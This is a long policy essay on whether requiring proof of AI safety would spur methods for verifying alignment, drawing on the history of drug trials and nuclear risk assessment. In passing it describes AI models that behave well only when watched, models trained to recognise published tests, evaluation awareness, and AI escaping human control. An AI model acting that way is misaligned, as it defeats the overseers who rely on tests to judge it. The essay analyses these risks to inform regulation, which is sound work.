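# Regulatory demand and the science of verifying AI alignment

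## The argument that a proof-of-safety rule would create its own science

A proof-of-safety requirement for artificial intelligence bars developers from deploying an AI system until they have shown that it is acceptably safe. "Proof" here means sufficient evidence, as it does when a drug maker applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not a mathematical proof. Campaigners and some researchers were asking for such a rule by 2023, and by 2026 it had support from leading figures in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said that AI companies should have to convince a regulator as drug makers do, with "about $1 billion worth of work", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block or reverse the release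 of models that fail, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*.

No accepted method yet exists for showing that a highly capable AI system will do what its makers intend, which is the most important evidence a proof-of-safety rule would require. Such a rule can have one of three results: the technology stops, developers satisfy the rule with something weaker than its drafters had in mind, or companies produce the evidence because they cannot sell without it and so pay people to work out how to get it. Many advocates of the rule are counting on the third result. Their expectation is a claim about how science responds to law, so it can be checked against other industries.

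### What a developer would have to show

An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct are what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Safety is broader, since it also covers what malicious people do with an obedient system and whether thieves can copy it. Engineers cannot establish alignment by reading a system's design, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical values that are set by training a neural network on data and feedback rather than written by hand. Alignment verification means producing evidence about alignment that an outsider with no stake in the result would accept.

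*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on what regulators might require from developers of high-risk AI, gives an example of what this could involve. Researchers could prepare a hundred models whose outputs are identical across some set of situations. Some would follow their developer's instructions, while an unknown number would do so only when they inferred that someone was paying attention. The developer would have to identify this second group by examining the models' internal workings on inputs where their outputs don't differ. The testers would then repeat the exercise in other settings and for other kinds of hidden danger. A developer that kept passing would have good reason to trust its tool to detect deception that researchers had planted, but the tool might still miss deception that arose by accident in training. In 2024 this was mostly a plan, and the paper conceded that research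 on model internals had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

A developer would normally present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. To judge one, the regulator needs an evidentiary standard, meaning a written and enforced account of what evidence is sufficient. US drug law has one in the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For AI, *Affirmative safety* proposes that the regulator list categories of risk and set a ceiling on each. Its illustrative ceiling for AI systems escaping human control on a wide scale is 1 in 100,000. Working out whether a particular model falls below that ceiling is much harder than writing it into a rule, so the regulator will be tempted to accept a proxy, something easy to measure, in place of the property the rule is about. Proxies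 for alignment include a month of adversarial testing that turned up nothing and a good score on a published test.

### The case in its advocates' terms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has turned the argument into a concrete scheme. The Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one needs a safety audit before deployment, including attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. A system strong in two needs an assessment, approved by national authorities, showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. A system strong in all three needs formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof, that it meets its specifications and will never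 resist being turned off. The scheme prohibits any system above a fixed amount of computing power until governments agree to lift the cap.

The Institute says these tiers "will drive companies to innovate to meet requirements", in what it calls a race to the top. Auditors can already do the work that the lowest of the three requires. The highest is a technology-forcing rule, which sets a target that existing methods cannot meet so that firms have to develop new ones. The Institute hopes firms will meet that target with AI, which it expects will soon write software together with proofs that the software behaves as specified. This software would replace the neural network, which cannot be verified.

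Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and AI researcher who chairs the Institute, made the argument to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 February (*Evidence*, 2026). He told members that it is "the company's job to innovate and demonstrate" and that the people to convince are independent experts appointed by the government (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He blamed the companies' present conduct on a lack of incentives rather than on the companies themselves.

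Tegmark had explained the mechanism more fully in late 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. By his rough estimate, leading AI companies spend 1% of their budgets on safety. He said drug companies spend far more than that on clinical trials because the first company to meet the standard makes the money. Safety researchers therefore help a drug company compete, and their colleagues do not see them as slowing things down. He also described how having to show that a product is safe can change the product. If a promising antibiotic contains lead, officials do not have to ban lead, because the company finds that it cannot show the lead to be safe and tries the drug without it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that cannot verify one design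 has a reason to look for another that is easier to verify.

### What has to hold at each step

The argument has several steps, any of which can fail. A government withholds market access until developers prove safety, so evidence of safety becomes worth paying for. Money and people move into methods for producing that evidence. The regulator says which methods it will accept, and those become a standard that all developers share.

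Withholding market access works only if the developer wants that market and the rule applies where the danger arises. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, points out that a company's internal use of a powerful model can carry unacceptable risks, and that thieves may steal a model the company has merely stored. A rule that applies only at public release addresses neither risk, and it weakens the incentive by leaving the developer free to profit from the system in-house. The incentive also depends on the size of the market. Tegmark predicted that American companies would threaten to leave Canada and then stay, as OpenAI stayed in the European Union after a similar threat. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because Europe is a much larger market than Canada.

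Safety evidence is worth paying for only if it is a company's cheapest way to get approval. A company may instead get more from spending its money on lobbying for a softer rule or perfecting its score on a proxy. Advocates can say with some confidence that demand for safety evidence is weak without a rule. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, described to the Canadian committee a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which evaluation and certification infrastructure is hard to build while no law requires anyone to use it, because it has no customers.

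The whole claim depends on money turning into methods, and the third witness at the same hearing denied this most sharply. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, told the committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. In his opening statement, which openparliament.ca also reproduces, he said that no amount of investment should be expected to change this in the foreseeable future. Krueger doubts that a rule would produce the science even though he considers the danger extreme and wants governments to stop the development of more powerful systems, if necessary by ending production of the chips.

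The regulator must be able to tell strong evidence from weak. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers capable of evaluating the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. *Certified Safe* (2024), although it favours approval regulation, lists groundwork that governments should seriously pursue before they apply it to frontier models, the most capable of their day.

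Developers do not know what to aim for until the regulator says what it will accept, but if it decides too early, it may entrench the wrong method. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, worried in 2023 that governments could lock in a framework such as outside testing of a model's behaviour, under which deception is very hard to detect. He feared that once passing was treated as synonymous with safety, getting companies to work on the real problem could become "essentially impossible".

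Finally, a shared standard has to keep working after everyone knows it. When Marcus welcomed a proposal for pre-release testing in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, a reader replied that companies would train their models to detect a published test and behave accordingly, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, might also arise without anyone intending it. Drug approval, the favourite precedent, does not have this weakness, because a drug cannot recognise a clinical trial. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would help, but the same reader pointed out that outsiders could then no longer check whether the regulator was being fair.

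### The objection that a rule presupposes the knowledge

In *Reframing the burden of proof*, an early contribution to this debate on the discussion forum LessWrong, Akash (2023) objected to a norm he had heard from people who worked on model evaluations, that a company may deploy a model as long as auditors find nothing wrong with it. He thought auditors might never have tests good enough to catch every danger, especially in a model with reasons to hide it, and would have less money, expertise and access than the companies. He therefore argued that companies should have to prove their models are safe. He admitted that nobody had concrete answers about what evidence would suffice, but thought the companies should also be responsible for finding out, and should be cautious until they did. The opposing view is that safety law records what people already know and cannot substitute for that knowledge.

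One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* replied that the most obvious reading of the proposal was a ban on all AI development. The commenter wrote that requiring developers to prove their models safe would make sense in a world where people clearly understood that some types of model were safe and wanted companies to show they were building those. If officials were unwilling to impose a ban, the commenter expected them to settle for a document of thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could write, or for proof of some narrow fact, such as that the model never outputs a racial slur. Another reader, who agreed with Akash, preferred to speak of a burden of evidence. This reader guessed that in practice a company would state that it had spent a certain amount on adversarial testing and found no problems, which is very nearly the norm Akash wanted to replace.

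In response to the worry about lock-in, Akash said regulators should be flexible about what evidence they accept, including arguments about how a developer trained its model. This is sensible, but it requires more expertise from the regulator.

Among the more libertarian critiques, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that no one can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so demanding such assurance means denying full access to the models to everyone except the companies. This is a sound objection to a rule that requires a literal guarantee, but a weaker one to a rule that requires only acceptable risk. It also concerns misuse by people more than the aims of the system. Another critique, Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argues that the advocates' own precedents,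 drug and nuclear licensing, are good models for killing off a new technology.

Ball makes the more searching argument in his debate with Tegmark, because he accepts that AI will need standards and objects to the order of events. He said that aviation regulators require positive statements about parts, for instance that a turbine has a certain chemistry and meets a certain technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. An approval regime for AI would need "affirmative statements about safety" too, and he did not see what they would be for such a general technology. Tegmark answered that the government need only ask for the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and leave the metallurgy to the company. The two accounts are compatible if engineers can use facts about the parts to calculate a figure for the whole. Engineers can do this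 for aircraft, but for large neural networks they have, at best, fragments of the theory they would need.

In Ball's account, standards develop through experience with a technology. People build it and spread it through the economy, courts deal with the harms, and eventually governments codify what practitioners have learned. Rules written before that experience tend to be unrealistic, and they become hard to change. His example was the FDA, whose trials measure average effects in large populations and are therefore poorly suited to cancer treatment now that doctors want to treat each patient's cancer as a different disease. He also feared that an agency with the power to refuse approval would attract people who wanted to use that power for other purposes, such as preventing job losses.

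Tegmark granted that learning from mistakes had worked for cars. He thought it stopped working for technologies where even one mistake could be too many, and he counted superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, among them. When he pressed Ball on whether the standards might arrive only after superintelligence, Ball said they might.

Ball also made a claim that bears on regulatory demand, the need for evidence that a legal requirement creates among those who must satisfy it. He said that if credible people devised a good test for catastrophic misalignment, the companies would probably run it without any law. On this view, the customer Aguirre considers missing already exists, and what is lacking is the test. The record of voluntary commitments casts some doubt on this. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, an essay on an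 earlier generation of company safety policies, observed that OpenAI's policy did not specifically commit it to high-assurance safety cases and that Google DeepMind's did not yet commit it to any safeguards. But declining to promise a safety case that nobody knows how to write is different from refusing to run a test that exists, so this record does not refute Ball's prediction.

In the essay that pleased Marcus, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a sequence closer to Ball's. Developers would at first share models voluntarily with a standards body, up to 30 days before release. Passing the body's assessment would become compulsory for the US market once the assessment had proved effective and robust. This avoids a rule nobody can satisfy, but gives up most of the pressure that was supposed to produce a method for proving safety.

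The debate's host, Liron Shapira, concluded that the two men's real disagreement was over the odds of catastrophe, which Tegmark put above 90% without regulation and Ball at about 0.01%. Those estimates explain how much delay each would accept, but not whether a rule would produce the missing methods. Tegmark and Krueger disagree on that question despite sharing much the same fears. Tegmark would support the rule even if it didn't produce the methods. He said in the debate that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and that waiting 20 years for one would be fine. For him, a rule that only stopped the most dangerous systems would still be a success. The claim that the rule would create its own science matters most to people who want the systems eventually, or who would not vote for a rule that was in effect a halt.

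### Three questions and two lags

The claim that regulatory demand creates the science raises three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is whether demand increases spending on methods, though the money could go mainly to paperwork. The second is whether it produces new methods. A rule may instead spread a technique that researchers had already developed for other reasons, which is useful but would not help where no such technique exists. The third is whether the methods would be ready before the systems they are meant to judge.

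Two lags can be compared across industries. The lag to a written standard is the number of years from a binding demand to the first official account of what evidence satisfies it. The lag to routine use is the number of years from the same demand until companies routinely produce such evidence and regulators routinely rely on it. An agency could publish guidance in the third year and wait until the fifteenth for companies to follow it reliably. A short lag to a written standard is not necessarily a good sign, since the quickest standard to write is one based on a proxy for safety.

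How quickly the science would need to develop depends on whether governments can enforce the rule. Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, while Ball expected standards to take shape over a decade or more. If governments could keep unverified systems from being built and used, the science could take as long as it needed. It faces a deadline because companies may use unverified systems internally, developers may build them in countries without the rule, and voters or ministers may tire of waiting.

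## The 1962 drug amendments and the randomized trial

Drug approval is the favourite precedent for a proof-of-safety rule, and the scientific method most closely associated with it is the randomized controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides which patients get a treatment and which serve as a comparison. In 1962 Congress required American drug makers to prove that new drugs work, and by the late 1970s controlled trials were the ordinary way to do it. British researchers had published a randomized trial in 1948, so the law cannot have created the method, but it may have turned a technique that some academics used into one that an entire industry had to pay for.

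### How a randomized trial supports a causal claim

If a doctor gives a new drug to 100 patients and 72 recover, the doctor has learned very little about whether the drug works, since many might have recovered anyway. Comparing them with untreated patients helps only if the two groups were alike before treatment.

Suppose that 200 people have an infection, half of them mildly and half severely, and that the drug being tested does nothing. Within a month, 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones recover regardless of treatment. If doctors choose who gets the drug and favor patients who look likely to recover, the drug can appear to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points. Assigning the drug by coin toss instead removes this apparent benefit.

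| Who decides | Group | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Drug | 80 | 20 | 72 |
| Doctors | No drug | 20 | 80 | 48 |
| Coin toss | Drug | about 50 | about 50 | about 60 |
| Coin toss | No drug | about 50 | about 50 | about 60 |

The researchers running the second trial don't need to know which cases are mild. Randomization balances the groups for both known and unknown influences on recovery, as *The Internet and Clinical Trials* explains, and no other way of assigning patients does that. The balance is never exact, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. With 100 patients in each group and a drug that has no effect, the recovery rates will differ by 14 percentage points or more about one time in 20. If a trial finds 75 recoveries against 55, chance is a poor explanation, and the drug is the only thing that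 differed systematically between the groups.

Researchers usually give the comparison group an inactive placebo so that patients do not know which group they are in. In a double-blind trial, the people assessing the patients do not know either, so their hopes for the drug cannot affect what they record.

### The method came before the law

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician, favoured randomization before the Second World War, according to *Evaluating treatments in health care*. He got the chance to use it in 1946, when Britain's Medical Research Council was investigating streptomycin, a new antibiotic, as a treatment for tuberculosis. The country could not afford enough of the drug for everyone. Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that this scarcity justified choosing recipients at random. The Council reported in 1948 that four of the 55 patients on streptomycin had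 died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. American researchers, who had ample supplies of streptomycin, treated their patients more effectively but got less conclusive data.

So a shortage prompted the most famous early use of the method, a publicly run trial that no drug law required. Over the following years, Hill and colleagues in North America worked out general criteria for testing drugs, including random assignment, double-blinding and fixed doses. But practice lagged well behind these criteria, and one expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

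In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry, mainly to look into prices. The companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, which drew attention to the research itself. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that a company doctor would often just hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

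The academics who testified knew what was wrong with this. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, told the senators that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". Harry Dowling of the University of Illinois explained the placebo effect, double-blinding and the need to compare groups of patients. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware used his testimony to work out what Congress had meant. So when Congress asked what good evidence would look like, experts could answer, but on Krueger's account nobody can yet do so for AI.

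### A safety law in 1938, an efficacy law in 1962

Federal law had required proof of safety for 24 years before it required proof that drugs work. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) puts the death toll at 107. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug. The Act called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not specify which methods. A company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

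This law kept thalidomide off the American market. A company applied in September 1960 to sell it as a sedative, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. The agency's historian John Swann recounts in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that she found the evidence closer to testimonials than to rigorous clinical work and sent the application back as incomplete. In early 1961, after a British journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently traced clusters of babies with stunted or missing limbs to thalidomide. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide and about 17 in the United States. Around 10 of the American cases came from samples that the company had distributed through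 more than 1,000 doctors in what it called an investigation.

The 1938 Act resembles the rule that AI campaigners want more closely than the 1962 law does, but it did little to advance the science of drug testing. Junod writes that methods for evaluating safety and efficacy "did not accelerate in tandem" with the agency's powers. The FDA did not use its authority over experimental drugs to regulate how companies ran trials until 1961. When its scientists published an outline of good trial methods in 1944, an accompanying note described it as an objective and "not a regulation". Kelsey had no official test to apply, and her success depended on her own judgement, informed by wartime research on how drugs reach the fetus. But demand under the 1938 Act was weak, because a company that submitted poor evidence would get approval by default unless an official objected in time. The Act is therefore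 weak evidence of what a strict safety rule would have achieved.

Kefauver's bill was struggling until his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. They ended approval by default and required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The phrase was a last-minute compromise, and the industry did not fully appreciate what it had agreed to, but a government lawyer saw that the wording "gives us all kinds of power". The drafters had nonetheless set a fairly low standard for the amount of evidence. A claim could pass even if most experts doubted it, as long as the studies behind it were sound.

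### What a trial of efficacy leaves out

Congress responded to a safety disaster mostly by requiring proof of efficacy. The law also tightened control of experimental drugs and required researchers to obtain patients' consent. But a well-run efficacy trial of thalidomide would probably have shown that it was a good sedative, and even a very large trial could have missed the birth defects if it enrolled no pregnant women.

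Trials are also poor at detecting harms that are rare among the people they do enrol. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will kill none of the 1,000 people who take it in a trial. When none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. (The chance of seeing no cases at a rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.) The largest trials before approval typically enrol several hundred to several thousand patients, according to Junod. Even if a harm doesn't appear in a trial of 3,000 people, it could still affect one patient in 1,000.

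Alignment verification is mostly a problem of this second kind. A developer has to show that something terrible and perhaps very unlikely will not happen. By the 3/*n* rule, directly testing a system against the 1-in-100,000 ceiling in *Affirmative safety* would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can stage even one wide-scale escape from human control as a test. Randomization would help with a different question, such as whether a new training technique makes a model deceive its users less often on a set of tasks. This is a question of efficacy, and a laboratory can settle it by comparing models trained with and without the technique. The laboratory would still not know how either model behaves outside those tasks.

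Drug regulators handle rare harms largely by watching for them after approval. Steven Galson, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that trials cannot predict all of a drug's effects, which is why the agency collects reports from doctors and companies and sometimes has to take a drug off the market. This works for drugs because a harm usually appears in a few patients before it affects many, and the company can stop selling the drug. It would not work for superintelligence if, as Tegmark believes, even one mistake could be too many.

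Before approving a drug, the FDA relies heavily on animal tests as a proxy for human safety, and these tests became fairly standardized in the years after 1962. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the amendments entrenched this proxy in a panic, and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because thalidomide does cause birth defects in rabbits, so testing a better-chosen species would have revealed the danger. But the entrenchment of animal testing is still an example of the lock-in that Hubinger feared for AI.

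### How the phrase acquired a meaning

Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled", and neither did the FDA for most of the 1960s. Companies learned what the agency wanted mainly from letters explaining its rejections. Officials were reluctant to advise companies in advance because they worried that helping to design a study would make it hard to judge the results neutrally.

The need to review old drugs forced the FDA to be explicit. After a two-year grace period, the amendments also applied to drugs the agency had already cleared for safety alone. The FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The FDA was already stretched by new applications, so in June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences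 to review the old ones.

The Academy recruited 180 specialists and divided them into 30 panels, each covering a category of drugs. *The Drug Efficacy Study*, by the National Academy of Sciences, describes how the panels judged every claim for every drug separately, making tens of thousands of decisions. They used material from the companies, the FDA's files and the medical literature, but members could also draw on their own experience, so the review fell short of the standard it was enforcing. The specialists on cardiovascular drugs found several categories in which nobody had run a well-designed controlled trial.

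The panels examined some 4,000 formulations from 237 firms. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, they rated about 7% ineffective, or ineffective as fixed combinations, and gave most of the rest mixed or intermediate verdicts such as "probably effective" and "possibly effective". That 7% is roughly 280 products, but the FDA eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations, according to Junod. The larger number presumably includes many with intermediate ratings whose makers never produced better evidence.

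The decisive fight was over Panalba, a capsule combining two antibiotics that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, described the dispute as a possible conflict between commercial and therapeutic goals. Thirty experts on infections had unanimously judged Panalba and its sister products, which brought in $30 million a year, ineffective as fixed combinations. One of Panalba's two ingredients also often caused rashes and liver trouble. Upjohn replied that 23,000 physicians prescribed Panalba regularly and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. The company also submitted 54 documents, but the FDA found only three studies in them with even partial controls.

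One of these compared a sister product with a single antibiotic in patients with bronchitis, and it had the same flaw as the doctors' choices in the worked example. Nine of the 60 patients on Upjohn's product were having their first attack, against three of the 63 in the comparison group. First attacks clear up more easily than chronic infections, so Upjohn's group had an advantage before treatment began. The paper did not make clear how patients were assigned to the groups. Herbert Ley, the FDA commissioner, concluded that the study was in effect uncontrolled even though it had a control group. In *Upjohn Co. v. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit agreed with him that neither the documents nor the drug's popularity amounted to substantial evidence.

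On 19 September 1969, Ley published his final order against Panalba and, with it, rules that described for the first time what kind of study would count as evidence. A study needed a written plan stating its objective, a way of assigning patients to groups without bias, and a method of analysis. It also needed a comparison with a placebo, with a drug already known to work, or, where a disease runs a predictable course, with the documented history of earlier patients. A company that wanted a hearing before losing approval for a drug had to show positive results from at least two clinical studies. The rules did not strictly require randomization, and by accepting historical comparisons they allowed studies without it. The double-blind randomized trial became the expected form as officials and companies applied the rules.

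The manufacturers' association sued, and a court struck the rules down in January 1970 because the FDA had not given the industry a chance to comment. The agency took comments and reissued the rules that May. Delaware's federal district court upheld the new version in October, and the Supreme Court endorsed it in 1973.

The FDA was writing down an existing scientific consensus, with help from William Beaver, the Georgetown University pharmacologist credited with the first draft. The rules described the criteria as principles that scientists had developed over many years and already accepted. The association also appeared to accept that the criteria were scientifically sound for new drugs. Its complaints were that old drugs deserved an easier test and that there were too few clinical investigators to retest them all.

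### How much the law caused

The published history contains few counts of controlled trials from before and after 1962. Junod gives only the 1951 estimate, with no later figure for comparison. There is a later indication of scale for one class of drugs, amphetamines. In the 1970s the FDA reviewed 200 recent trials of them, involving 10,000 patients. Even a complete yearly series could not separate the law's effect from that of other changes at the time. Funding for medical and scientific research in the United States grew from $161 million in 1950 to over $2.5 billion in 1968, and much of it went to academics who designed their own trials. Statisticians were gaining influence over how researchers ran trials. Britain had led the way in controlled trials without any efficacy law. Upjohn's medical spokesman told the FDA in 1969 that there had been a trend toward quantitative studies for 10 or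 15 years, which puts its start before the amendments.

Yet the Panalba case is also the best evidence that the law mattered. Upjohn knew about the trend and had a product worth $30 million a year. It estimated that a proper study would take about two years, but in 12 years of sales it had not completed one that could support its claims. Public funding and the example of academic researchers had shown how to run a controlled trial, but they had not given Upjohn a reason to pay for one.

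Germany offers a rough comparison. Its 1961 law required companies only to notify the authorities of their products, and a 1976 law made them prove efficacy. Scientific societies then spent several years discussing how to do that, and randomized trials of numerous products followed in the 1980s, according to *60 years of Cimicifuga racemosa medicinal products*, a history of a herbal remedy. German companies could have read about such trials in the British and American literature at any time in the previous 30 years. The timing suggests that the legal requirement prompted the trials, although the history of one remedy is limited evidence about a whole industry.

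Surgery is a second comparison. *A defense of surgical procedures regulation* notes that the FDA expects two full randomized trials for a new drug. A surgeon can try a new operation without FDA approval. Randomized trials are much less common in surgery, even though surgeons work in the same universities as drug researchers and can consult the same statisticians. Part of the reason is that a placebo operation is harder to justify than a placebo pill.

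Galson, an FDA official, told Meadows that controlled trials were "still developing" before 1962 and that the agency's enforcement of the amendments "contributed greatly" to making them the standard. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is modest and fits the evidence. The law made companies pay for trials they had avoided and gave the agency a reason to learn how to judge them, at a time when scientists at the National Institutes of Health knew more about good trials than its own staff. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, credit the law with laying the groundwork for phased trials, now the standard sequence from small studies of dosage and side effects to large tests of efficacy. That is a real refinement, but the basic logic of the randomized trial did not come from the amendments.

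### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. He found that the number of new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market, fell by more than half after 1962, and he attributed the fall to the amendments. He also found little sign that the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective had fallen, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

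Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, and that a law against useless drugs ought to reduce the number of drugs. Peltzman had anticipated the second point with his finding about ineffective drugs, but that finding relied on indirect measures of how well drugs worked. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. The number of new drugs per unit of research spending had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused part of the decline. The rest had causes that Britain shared, perhaps including that the easy discoveries had already been made.

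The complaint became known as the "drug lag", and it changed how the FDA worked. In the mid-1970s officials became more willing to meet with companies partway through testing. By 1982, according to *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs*, the government was also reconsidering how it interpreted "substantial evidence". The agency later approved some drugs based on proxies, such as lower cholesterol instead of fewer heart attacks, and in 1992 it adopted rules that explicitly allowed this for faster approvals. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, a study of drugs approved in 2020, describes the FDA as having broad discretion over the evidence it accepts and standards that have loosened over time.

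Congress also did not give the FDA the funds to carry out its new duties in 1962, so the agency had to rely on outside experts to review old drugs. Distillations, a history of science magazine, argues that Congress has underfunded each major drug reform since. The agency's solutions have tended to give companies a larger part in their own regulation.

### The two lags

Proof of efficacy became a legal requirement in October 1962. The FDA did not describe the evidence that would meet it until September 1969 and did not have a valid rule until May 1970, so a written standard took seven to eight years.

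The lag to routine use is harder to date. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that companies in the late 1960s and early 1970s often submitted studies with no written protocol and almost never had a statistical plan. During the late 1970s the agency worked with outside experts and the industry on guidelines for nearly 30 classes of drugs, describing in detail the study designs and data it expected. If good trials became normal in the second half of that decade, the lag from 1962 was about 15 years. The randomized trial had already been in print for 14 years by 1962. After the 1938 demand for proof of safety, a fairly standard set of animal tests took more than 25 years to arrive.

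## Nuclear licensing and probabilistic risk assessment

Reactor licensing is a closer precedent for alignment verification than drug approval because its main concern is rare disasters. Engineers now assess this risk with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate how often the plant will have a serious accident. American law has required a federal agency to protect the public from reactors since 1954, but nobody produced a credible PRA until the mid-1970s.

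### Licensing without probabilities

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and ensuring "adequate protection" of the public, according to *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The AEC had almost no accident record from which to estimate risk, so it based its rules mainly on experience, test results and expert judgement, according to the NRC.

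In this approach, called deterministic, the designer assumes that certain accidents happen and shows that the plant survives them. These design-basis accidents included a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) explains that a loss of outside power was credible enough for designers to consider, but a meteor strike was not. For each accident, the designer uses pessimistic assumptions to calculate quantities such as the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel and the radiation dose at the edge of the site. Every result has to stay below a limit that leaves an engineering margin.

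Regulators also required defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each there in case the others fail. Careful construction makes accidents less likely, and safety systems deal with those that happen anyway. A containment building holds in whatever radioactive material gets past the safety systems. The plant's distance from towns and its evacuation plans limit the number of people exposed.

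The designer therefore had to say what could go wrong and how bad it would be, but not how likely it was, and did not have to address accidents missing from the list. Surviving the listed accidents was a proxy for safety, and a far better one than the earlier proxy, distance from people. In about 1950 an AEC advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles, and a modern one producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17. The committee said it had to be this cautious because it knew so little. The formula soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium.

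### A worked example

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely an accident is. It combines event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first malfunction, with fault trees, which work backward from the failure of one system to the parts that could have caused it.

Suppose a small cooling pipe leaks once in 100 years of reactor operation. The plant must first shut down the nuclear reaction, and this fails once in 100,000 attempts. Emergency pumps must then keep water over the fuel, which stays dangerously hot after shutdown. If either system fails, the core melts. The containment building fails to hold the radioactive material in one melt out of ten.

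A fault tree gives the failure rate for emergency cooling. The plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and a valve that both depend on. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the valve once in 10,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve does. The chance that both pumps fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the valve brings the total to about 2 in 10,000.

Multiplying the two pump failure rates is valid only if the pumps fail independently. In Bartel's example of a common-cause failure, two pumps fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps. Shared causes then disable both pumps 10 times in 10,000 attempts. Independent failures add about 0.8 (0.009 × 0.009 × 10,000), and valve failures add 1. Cooling therefore fails about 11.8 times in 10,000, nearly six times the rate calculated by assuming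 independence.

| What happens after the leak | Times per million reactor-years, independent pumps | Times per million reactor-years, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and cooling work | about 9,998 | about 9,988 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Shutdown fails, containment holds | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shutdown fails, containment fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
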